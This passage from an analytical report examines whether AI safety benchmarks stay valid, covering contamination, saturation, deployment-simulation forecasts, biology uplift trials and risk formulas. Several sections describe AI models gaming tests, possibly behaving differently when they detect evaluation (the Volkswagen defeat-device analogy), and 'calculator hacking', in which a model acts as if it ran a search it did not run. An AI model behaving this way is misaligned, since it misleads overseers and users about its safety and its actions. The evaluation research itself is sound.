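If all ten developers raise their scores by the same amount by training for the test, the ranking doesn't change, and a buyer who picks the top model does as well as before. But a regulator who accepts every model above a fixed score will admit models that would once have failed. Comparisons between models become distorted when some developers train for the test more than others.

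True safety can also suffer, which is the damage Campbell described. Suppose a week of safety work raises S by 0.1, and a week of practice on benchmark prompts raises E by 0.3. A developer whose customers look only at M will spend ten spare weeks on practice and gain 3 points without making the model any safer. Without the benchmark, it might have spent some of those weeks on safety.

Training for a test can also improve the behavior the test is meant to measure. If a developer teaches a model to refuse requests for phishing emails, the model's score and safety may both rise, just as lessons for a driving test usually produce better drivers. How much a buyer can still learn from the benchmark depends on how far the improvement carries over to requests outside the test.

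### Memorised answers and practised formats

Contamination is the closest AI equivalent of what the Texarkana contractors did. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how it happens. Questions from a common source may end up in both the training data and the test, or the training data may contain near-copies of test questions. Developers can search for exact matches and remove them, but this misses paraphrased questions and datasets that others derived from the benchmark.

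Contamination happens at leading companies. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*). *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. This estimate doesn't show how much scores rose, but the paper also cites research that found exposure can raise scores significantly.

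Models can also score higher on a test by practising its type of question, without seeing the test itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied this in 56 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on the knowledge test MMLU and 19 points on the school mathematics test GSM8K.

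The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. This suggests that the newer models had already received most of the relevant training.

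Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the extra training to only some copies of the older models. Those copies beat the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. In the second, they changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well in this format, but the newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice. Switching MMLU from listed options to the probability format eliminated the newer models' lead on that test.

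The newer models were apparently better at multiple choice but didn't know more than the older ones. Memorised questions can't explain this, since the questions were the same in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard practising for the test as cheating. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers never banned, and propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

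That remedy suits researchers who want to compare how models were built, but it is less suited to safety testing, because a school needs to know how a chatbot behaves as sold, not how it would behave after standard refusal training. The experiments also covered only capability. Something similar could happen if developers trained their models on short, blunt harmful requests, the most common kind in refusal tests, but these results don't show that it has.

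### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the end result of this pressure in leaderboard data for 60 text benchmarks. They consider a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models, and measure this with an index from 0 to 1:

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by the standard error of that gap. A small gap gives a small R and an index near 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

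The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. The mathematics test MATH-500 therefore counts as having about 22 questions instead of 500. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, compared with 0.14 under the ordinary standard error. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the actual numbers of questions, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% kept the same saturation category. The study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks.

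Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula produces a lower saturation index for a larger test with the same scores. If MATH-500 had 10,000 questions and the same scores, its index would drop from 0.92 to 0.68. A benchmark's popularity made no clear difference after adjusting for its age, and neither did using open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to saturate more slowly than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

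Saturation isn't always a sign of Goodhart's law. If every model can do school arithmetic, a valid arithmetic test should be saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues say this would be good news. The index can also be high when progress has stalled on a test that models haven't solved. LiveBench, which its designers update regularly, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79%.

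#### What is known about safety benchmarks

Very few of the 60 benchmarks test safety. Those that do include AIR-Bench 2024 and TruthfulQA, which has a moderate index of 0.55. The statistical studies described earlier add some evidence that scores cluster near the top on three of the HELM Safety datasets and on Anthropic's hostile prompts.

These results don't show why the scores are so high. Developers may have made models that refuse harmful requests in general, or models that refuse only those phrased like the ones in well-known tests. Researchers could check by writing new prompts of the same kind and giving them to the same models, as others have done with ImageNet, an image recognition test. If a model scored 95% on the old prompts and 80% on equally difficult new ones, some of its success would be specific to the old test.

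Safety tests can also go out of date even if no one trains models to do well on them. Gasser and colleagues point out that a fixed test of resistance to jailbreaks becomes less informative when attackers invent new methods. Capability tests don't have to keep up with attackers, so safety tests may well lose their value faster, but evidence from capability benchmarks can't establish whether they do.

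A saturated safety test still has some use. It no longer helps a buyer choose between leading models, but if a new version scores 70% where every earlier one scored 98%, its developer has good reason to investigate.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran until the test ended. Gasser and colleagues use the case to show how a company can adapt to a test rather than to the regulation's purpose.

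AI safety tests resemble car tests in several ways. Both have fixed features that distinguish them from ordinary use, such as the movements of a car on rollers or a series of blunt requests for poisons. Passing is worth money, and officials and customers rely on the result because they can't easily check the product themselves. An AI company could cheat in the same way by adding a filter that recognises benchmark prompts and makes the model stricter when they appear.

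Volkswagen's engineers knew what they were building, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone can produce such behaviour, much as predators cause prey to evolve camouflage, and that this is "no longer hypothetical". Models recognise many tests, but experiments on whether this changes their behaviour have had mixed results, so it's unclear how often they learn to behave differently by accident. Recognising a test also matters less if the model is equally suspicious in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that a test can still represent real use reasonably well when the tasks themselves arouse suspicion and real users set the same tasks.

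Intent also matters for enforcement. Investigators who suspect a carmaker of cheating can look for the code that detects a test and the people who wrote it. But a behaviour that a model picked up in training is spread across billions of numerical weights, and there may be no engineer who intended it.

Cars are also easier than chatbots to check outside the laboratory. Researchers can attach equipment to an exhaust pipe, drive on ordinary roads and compare the result with the official limit in the same units. There is no agreed unit for the harm a chatbot does, and the company usually controls the records of what users asked it. But Volkswagen had to meet a legal limit, whereas few laws set a pass mark for AI safety, so AI companies have less reason to deceive a regulator, though they may still want to impress customers.

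### Is decay inevitable?

Gasser and colleagues argue that safety tests belong to the same system of competition as the models they measure, and that every metric becomes less reliable under enough pressure. Replacing an unreliable benchmark with a harder one only delays the problem. They therefore want institutions to continually examine their own measurements, and propose three principles.

The first is self-review, which they call reflexivity. An oversight body should regularly ask whether its categories still make sense, who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure, instead of only checking whether a number has gone up. They cite as a working example the plans that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for AI medical devices. These plans set out in advance how a device may change and how its maker will validate the changes. The example fits only partly, because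 the plans deal mainly with changes to the device and not with doubts about the test.

They also recommend using several measures that constrain one another. A hiring system, for instance, could be tested separately on whether it finds suitable candidates, selects different groups at equal rates and produces results that hold up over time. For chatbots, refusal and over-refusal make a natural pair, since no model can do well on both by refusing everything.

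If the buyer in the earlier calculation averages two tests of the same safety S with independent errors, the expected safety of the top-scoring of ten models rises from 1.09 to 1.26. But averaging does little to prevent manipulation, because a developer who adds 10 points to one test still adds 5 to the average. Requiring a good result on each test works better, since the developer then has to manipulate both. Campbell also thought that multiple indicators would help, but acknowledged that an earlier critic of performance measures doubted it.

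The third principle is to learn from how benchmarks decay. Oversight bodies should watch for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, contamination, and benchmark gains without matching real-world gains. Every major evaluation framework should have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless somebody shows that it still works. This would deal with the many abandoned benchmarks that people keep citing because nobody has withdrawn them. It would also cost money and interrupt comparisons over time, and somebody independent would have to do the checking, like the outside evaluator in Texarkana who discovered what the contractors were teaching.

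These proposals are sensible even if decay isn't inevitable, and Gasser and colleagues overstate the case that it is. They write that models learn from an evaluation while it is happening. This can be true when a developer uses the benchmark as a reward in training, but an ordinary test doesn't change a model's weights, so the model learns nothing from it until the developer trains it again. About half of the benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were not highly saturated, including many of the old ones. How fast a measure decays seems to depend on how much anyone gains by raising it and how easily they can do so without improving what it measures. A test's designer can influence at least the second factor.

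### Hidden, refreshed and blind tests

The obvious way to make cheating harder is to keep the questions secret. MLCommons hides half of AILuminate's prompts, and NIST's new blind-testing programme withholds its data from developers. The best evidence for this approach is research on contamination, which shows that models score higher on questions they have seen. Akhtar and colleagues cite a demonstration in which training directly on test questions produced nearly perfect scores.

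Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and warned designers not to rely on secrecy alone. Their comparison is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If private benchmarks saturate half the time, roughly the rate for the whole sample, there is a one in 16 chance that none of the four would have saturated, so even that result would not have proved much about whether secrecy helps.

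Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy works. A hidden test is meant to prevent undeserved gains, but if models really improve, their scores on it should still rise and eventually bunch together near the top. A better check is to compare a model's results on public and hidden questions of equal difficulty. Much higher scores on the public questions would suggest that the model had memorised them or that its developer had trained it on something very similar.

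Keeping a test secret doesn't stop developers from training models on the same type of question. Such training accounted for the newer models' lead in the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. A developer that knows a hidden test consists of short harmful requests can write thousands of its own to train on. To counter this, the tester has to vary the form of the test as well as its content, for example by adding long conversations or asking for harmful help in the middle of an innocent task.

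Regular updates have a similar limit. New questions can't have been in an older model's training data, so they should reduce memorisation. But both of the regularly updated tests that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, were highly saturated. Nobody knows how saturated they would have been without updates, so these results don't show that updating is useless. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend it, along with larger tests and rules for when to retire a benchmark.

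A hidden test can also leak through its scores. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same hidden questions as a separate way for a test to influence a model. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 90%, to a hidden test of 1,000 prompts. Chance alone moves each score by about one percentage point, and if these errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average nearly 92%. The developer can publish that score without having seen any of the prompts or improved the model. A tester can prevent this by limiting attempts or by testing the developer's final choice on new prompts.

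## Do safety scores predict what happens outside the test?

Even an honestly reported safety score may be a poor guide to what happens once people use the model. There is little evidence that safety scores predict real-world behaviour, and no published study seems to have compared the scores of many models with counts of the harm those models later caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. These failures don't prove the benchmarks wrong, since a model that passes 98% of a test should be expected to fail sometimes.

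### What a good study would need

Suppose twelve chatbots are tested on Refusal-10 before release, and investigators count the confirmed frauds each one helped with over the next year. They would have to divide each count by the chatbot's number of conversations, because a popular chatbot will be involved in more frauds than an obscure one that behaves the same way. If the chatbots with higher scores then had fewer frauds per million conversations, the scores would have predicted actual harm.

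Such a study would still be hard to interpret. Few victims of a phishing email can tell which model wrote it, so the count would miss many frauds. Companies seldom release a model that fails badly, so the twelve scores would probably be close together, which would weaken any correlation. Universities have the same problem when they compare entrance exam results with the grades of the students they admitted. And if a poor fraud score leads a developer to retrain its model, the released version may cause little fraud, and the test can seem to have predicted badly even though it was useful.

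Researchers without data on real-world harm have to compare safety scores with substitute criteria from outside the test, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) did in its audit of safety tests for AI agents. The audit found a problem that makes accurate prediction unlikely. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models.

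### Forecasts checked against user logs

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what its models do after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including forbidden sexual content and lying to users about tool use. It compared two ways of forecasting how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave in real conversations.

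The first was a benchmark called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on it in its system cards. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the benchmark predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

The second method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model. The researchers cut off each conversation after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then counted the misbehaviour. The method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the types of content that Challenging Prompts covers, and 84% for all 20 categories.

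One likely reason for the difference is that a model can get better on a few hundred notorious prompts and worse on ordinary ones, which are far more common. Simulated conversations also look less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of conventional evaluations as tests. It labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones.

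The 54% figure is imprecise because it covers only nine kinds of content and a few releases. OpenAI also chose the prompts to stress models, not to forecast rates. The result is a reason for caution about using a hard benchmark as a forecast, but it doesn't show how well HarmBench or AILuminate would work as forecasts.

Deployment simulation also has clear limits. Over 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of this is probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, simulation was no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had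 run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real product.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates. If it misses subtle manipulation both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. The study is good evidence that behaviour in a representative sample predicts behaviour in use, but it didn't measure whether the behaviour harmed anyone.

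### Who can see what happens after release

Companies can run graders over their own traffic and decide what to publish, but outsiders generally can't see the conversations. Even OpenAI's study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and products other companies had built on OpenAI's models, so its rates cover only part of the models' use. Logs also seldom show what people did after reading a model's response.

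A public dataset can partly replace private logs. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting misbehaviour rates correlated at 0.65 with the real ones, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. An outsider could use this method to learn which problems are common and which are rare, but not whether a particular problem affects one conversation in 1,000 or one in 5,000.

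The method's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with tool use and long tasks as in the other categories. WildChat's short, old conversations contain little of this kind of work. For companies that sell agents, this public substitute therefore works least well for the kind of use that is growing.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that both methods covered, this ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). This is encouraging for Petri, but it shows agreement with another test rather than with real events. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, which could explain much of the agreement.

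Williams and colleagues recommend that developers publish their forecasts before release and the real rates afterwards. This improvement would take little extra work for a company that already monitors its traffic, because it has both numbers. After several releases, outsiders would know how far to trust the company's forecasts. They would still have to trust the company's grader, unless an auditor could check some of its verdicts against the original conversations.

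### When a test overstates the danger

Tests can also make a product look worse than it is in use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, on four published sets of test prompts and then examined 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. On the tests about suicide and self-harm, Ash failed 0.4% to 11.3% of the time, while general-purpose models failed 29% to 54%. In the real conversations, clinical psychologists confirmed three cases (0.015%) in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources.

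The gap between the test results and the real-world failure rate is smaller than it looks, because every test prompt was about a risky subject, while most real conversations were not. Among real conversations that a judge model flagged as possibly involving suicide or self-harm, the failure rate was 0.38%, just below the lowest test result. The researchers also tested the chatbot's model alone, whereas the real product has a second system that checks for signs of danger and displays crisis resources. The definitions of failure also differed. One test counted direct answers to questions about suicide, including questions that clinicians considered low-risk, while the audit counted missing crisis resources.

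The tests therefore measured the model, while the audit measured the product, which is a good reason not to assume that users will experience the model's failure rate. The study can't show whether the tests rank products correctly, because it had real conversations from only one product. Four of its six authors worked for Slingshot AI. The audit could also have missed conversations that neither the judge model nor the second system flagged, and it didn't track what happened to users afterwards.

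### Biology: from written questions to the laboratory

Biology is one of the few fields where written tests can be compared with a physical outcome. A high score on these tests is a warning, because they measure knowledge that could help someone do dangerous work. Several companies use them to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner with access to such a model could do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

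Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know who had used AI.

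| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the task on which AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the results together | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, but this is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

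Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and the combined estimate gives about an 85% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The results are evidence against assuming that a model which beats experts on written questions will turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. They don't show that the written tests are bad measures of knowledge. They also can't show whether higher-scoring models help people more than lower-scoring ones, because everyone in the AI group could use all the models. Testing that would require giving different groups models with different scores, which would be expensive, since a single comparison took 153 people eight weeks.

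#### Where the advantage disappeared

AI helps beginners much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of written problems. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices' answers left out some of what the models knew. The two studies had different participants and tasks, but together they suggest that much of the advantage on written problems does not carry over to laboratory work.

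One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills. This fits with participants in both groups of the trial rating YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. People who used the models more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

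The models' advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, which found that the advice was often incorrect. Good results on experts' questions had therefore overstated even the quality of the written advice that beginners would get.

#### Why the result doesn't apply to later models

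Inaccurate advice was an obstacle in the trial, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, so better chatbots might have helped more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. Later users may also be more practised at getting useful answers, and newer tools can connect models to specialised software or automate some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

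The trial didn't set an upper limit even for the models it tested, because its participants were beginners who could work only during the sessions. In other ways the work was easier than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't require participants to combine the steps into one project. These differences affect the results in opposite directions, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

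Even success in the laboratory is only a proxy for harm. Before the results were known, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They greatly overestimated the AI group's success rate, although their expected ratio of 2.25 lies within the trial's wide interval. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also associated a hypothetical future finding that AI made success five times as likely with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, but it suggests that a regulator shouldn't read a fivefold increase in laboratory success as a fivefold increase in risk.

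### What a clean result rules out

As in the earlier calculation, a model that refuses 300 out of 300 requests could still fail about 1% of the time. The same reasoning gives an upper limit for a test of any size. If the prompts are a random sample of real requests and the true failure rate is p, the 95% upper limit after n passes out of n is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n for any large test.

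| Prompts, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 12,000 (the size of AILuminate's hidden set) | 0.025% | 250 |
| 100,000 (the size of the WildChat sample) | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These limits hold only if the scorer catches every failure. If the judge model catches only half of them, each limit doubles, so the limit after 300 apparent passes would be 20,000 failures per million requests.

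The limits also apply only to requests like those in the test. Even a test of three million blunt requests in English does not measure how often the model fails in Welsh, in the fortieth message of a conversation, or when it can send emails.

Very rare failures are hard to find even in a representative sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If 1% of conversations concern weapons, and a model fails in 2 of 100,000 tests drawn from those conversations, the estimated contribution to the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.00002, or two failures per 10 million conversations. This takes far fewer tests than sampling 10 million ordinary conversations,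 but the evaluator has to know in advance which conversations are risky.

### Turning a score into an estimate of risk

A refusal rate also leaves out how often people ask for each kind of harmful help. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate comes from a benchmark, and prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. The paper applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalence from WildChat.

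| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real queries | Expected harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content but not the prevalence figures, so it wrongly shows violence as the larger exposure. The main text's results also don't match its own rates, which would give about 1,500 for violence and 9,000 for sexual content under the formula.

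The model's refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only four percentage points, but the expected numbers of harmful answers differ almost tenfold. A developer that looked only at refusal rates could miss this. But the formula doesn't change how models rank within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence.

It also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts in the same category. Real users may ask for milder things, or rephrase a request until the model answers. WildChat's users are probably not typical of the people who use a school's or a bank's chatbot. The formula also counts every harmful answer equally, however serious.

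To allow for this, Yu and colleagues add a third factor:

risk = failure rate × prevalence × severity

A product's estimated burden can depend mainly on how many people use it. In an example about teenagers' mental health, two models give below-standard answers equally often, but one has an estimated burden about 14 times as large, mainly because its platform has about 20 times the other's share of use. The published figures don't all match the stated shares, so the exact ratio is doubtful. The total burden is relevant to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, but the failure rate, which is the same for both products, is more relevant to a parent choosing between them.

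Their most detailed example estimates what copyright violations might cost a small chatbot service each year.

| Factor | Basis for the estimate | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 1,000 daily users with ten queries each | 3 million |
| Share that are jailbreaks seeking copyrighted text | Share of all WildChat queries that follow well-known jailbreak patterns | 1% |
| Share of those that succeed | GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench | 1% |
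| Share of successes that lead to a legal claim | American copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices | 0.1% |
| Cost of a claim | A typical award in American courts | $30,000 |

Multiplying these gives about $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a prediction, and several of the factors are very uncertain. The second factor is probably too high because most jailbreaks don't seek copyrighted text, although it leaves out people who ask for a song lyric without a jailbreak. The fourth may also be too high, because takedown notices usually concern material on public websites, and copyright owners seldom see private chats.

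The example's estimate of the cost of a claim is probably too low. The formula requires the average award, but the example uses the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which a few very large awards hardly affect. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the average is about $400,000, and the estimated annual cost rises to well over $100,000.

A company can still use such a rough calculation to find out which numbers matter most and are worth measuring properly. It may also learn that one problem is probably a hundred times as large as another, which is enough to decide what to work on first. But it can't use the calculation to certify that a product's risk is below a legal or commercial limit. In the copyright example, the same benchmark score would give a result of about $100 a year with the paper's low figure for a single award and about $1 million with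 its high figure.

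## How to judge whether a flawed benchmark is still worth using

A score that is too rough to certify a product may still help its developer decide what to fix first. Nearly all benchmarks have faults, so insisting on a faultless one would leave few to choose from. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, most of them capability tests. Evaluators usually have to choose between a flawed score, other flawed evidence, and no evidence.

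### Improving a model and approving it

In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven distinguished two kinds of evaluation. Formative evaluation happens during development and helps people improve what is being evaluated. Summative evaluation happens at the end, when somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. Koyejo applies this distinction to AI benchmarks, comparing formative use to a compass and summative use to a certificate.

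Suppose a developer wants to know whether a week of training made a model better at refusing fraud requests. A test that reports a 90% refusal rate when the true rate is 80% does little harm if it is off by about the same amount every week. But an official deciding whether a 90% refusal rate is safe enough needs that figure to be accurate.

Koyejo points out that people often confuse who acts on a score with how they interpret it. The two questions can combine in four ways:

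| Who acts | Score read as a comparison | Score read as a level |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Is this version better than the last one? | Does this version meet our limit for release? |
| Someone outside | Which of these products scores best? | Is this product safe enough to permit? |

Problems arise when people use a score meant for one of these purposes to serve another. The best of ten products on a leaderboard may still be unsafe, so a buyer who treats first place as approval is mistaking a ranking for evidence that the product is safe enough.

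Who is harmed by a mistake also depends on how the benchmark is used. A developer who misreads a score during development may waste a few weeks of training. If an unready product passes a final check, the people it harms usually had no part in the testing. Koyejo thinks regulators are in the hardest position. A company can run a pilot before it commits to a product, but a regulator often has to rely on public evidence beforehand or act after the harm is done. Companies will also adapt to whatever test the regulator requires.

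Koyejo concedes that optimizing for a bad benchmark during development can lead to harm later, but adds that this happens only if the final check misses the problem. A final check that uses the same benchmark offers little protection, because it will miss the same problems.

### A test that kept the order and lost the level

The best evidence that a flawed benchmark can still be a useful guide comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of two famous tests that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. For one of them, ImageNet, they collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, that had been uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They paid crowdworkers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions as before. The new test had 10,000 images, enough to measure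 a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scored 70% would score about 58%. If the later models had scored higher only because researchers tuned them to the old images, they should have lost the most on the new test, but they lost slightly less than the others.

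The researchers also found that measured accuracy depended heavily on a detail of data cleaning that few readers would have noticed. They built three new test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, and varied only how readily crowdworkers had matched the images to their labels. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test for the set with the most readily matched images, and 12 points lower for the set most like the original in this respect.

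The order was less stable near the top. The original leader fell to third place and the model in fourth rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test. The models' scores on the old test ranged from 21% to 83%, and gaps that large make an order easier to preserve. Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out that years of tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

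#### Why the order held

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this could happen, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty and every AI model has one level of skill. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model with skill s has an accuracy of

Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 76% and 64%. If the images get harder and μ rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 50%. Both scores drop, but the more skilled model still leads, and it would lead on any test that this formula describes.

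The argument holds only if the test measures one skill. Safety tests often mix several tendencies, as the statistical studies of HarmBench and other refusal tests found. Suppose Model A refuses 95% of blunt harmful requests and 60% of disguised ones, and Model B refuses 85% and 75%. On a test with 80% blunt requests, Model A scores higher, 88% to 83%. On a test with equal numbers of each, Model B scores higher, 80% to 77.5%, even though nobody has cheated and neither model has changed.

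#### Whether safety scores keep their order

The evidence on safety benchmarks is mixed. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 versions of the judge model's instructions. The rankings agreed closely, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. On average, changing the instructions reversed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models stayed in place, and the reversals were mostly among the four in between. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern when they changed both prompts and scorers.

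*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examined small language models and varied only how it treated responses that the judge had labelled ambiguous. Counting these responses differently, or leaving them out, substantially reordered the models on AIR-Bench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. Rankings were fairly stable on Simple Safety Tests, where fewer responses were ambiguous.

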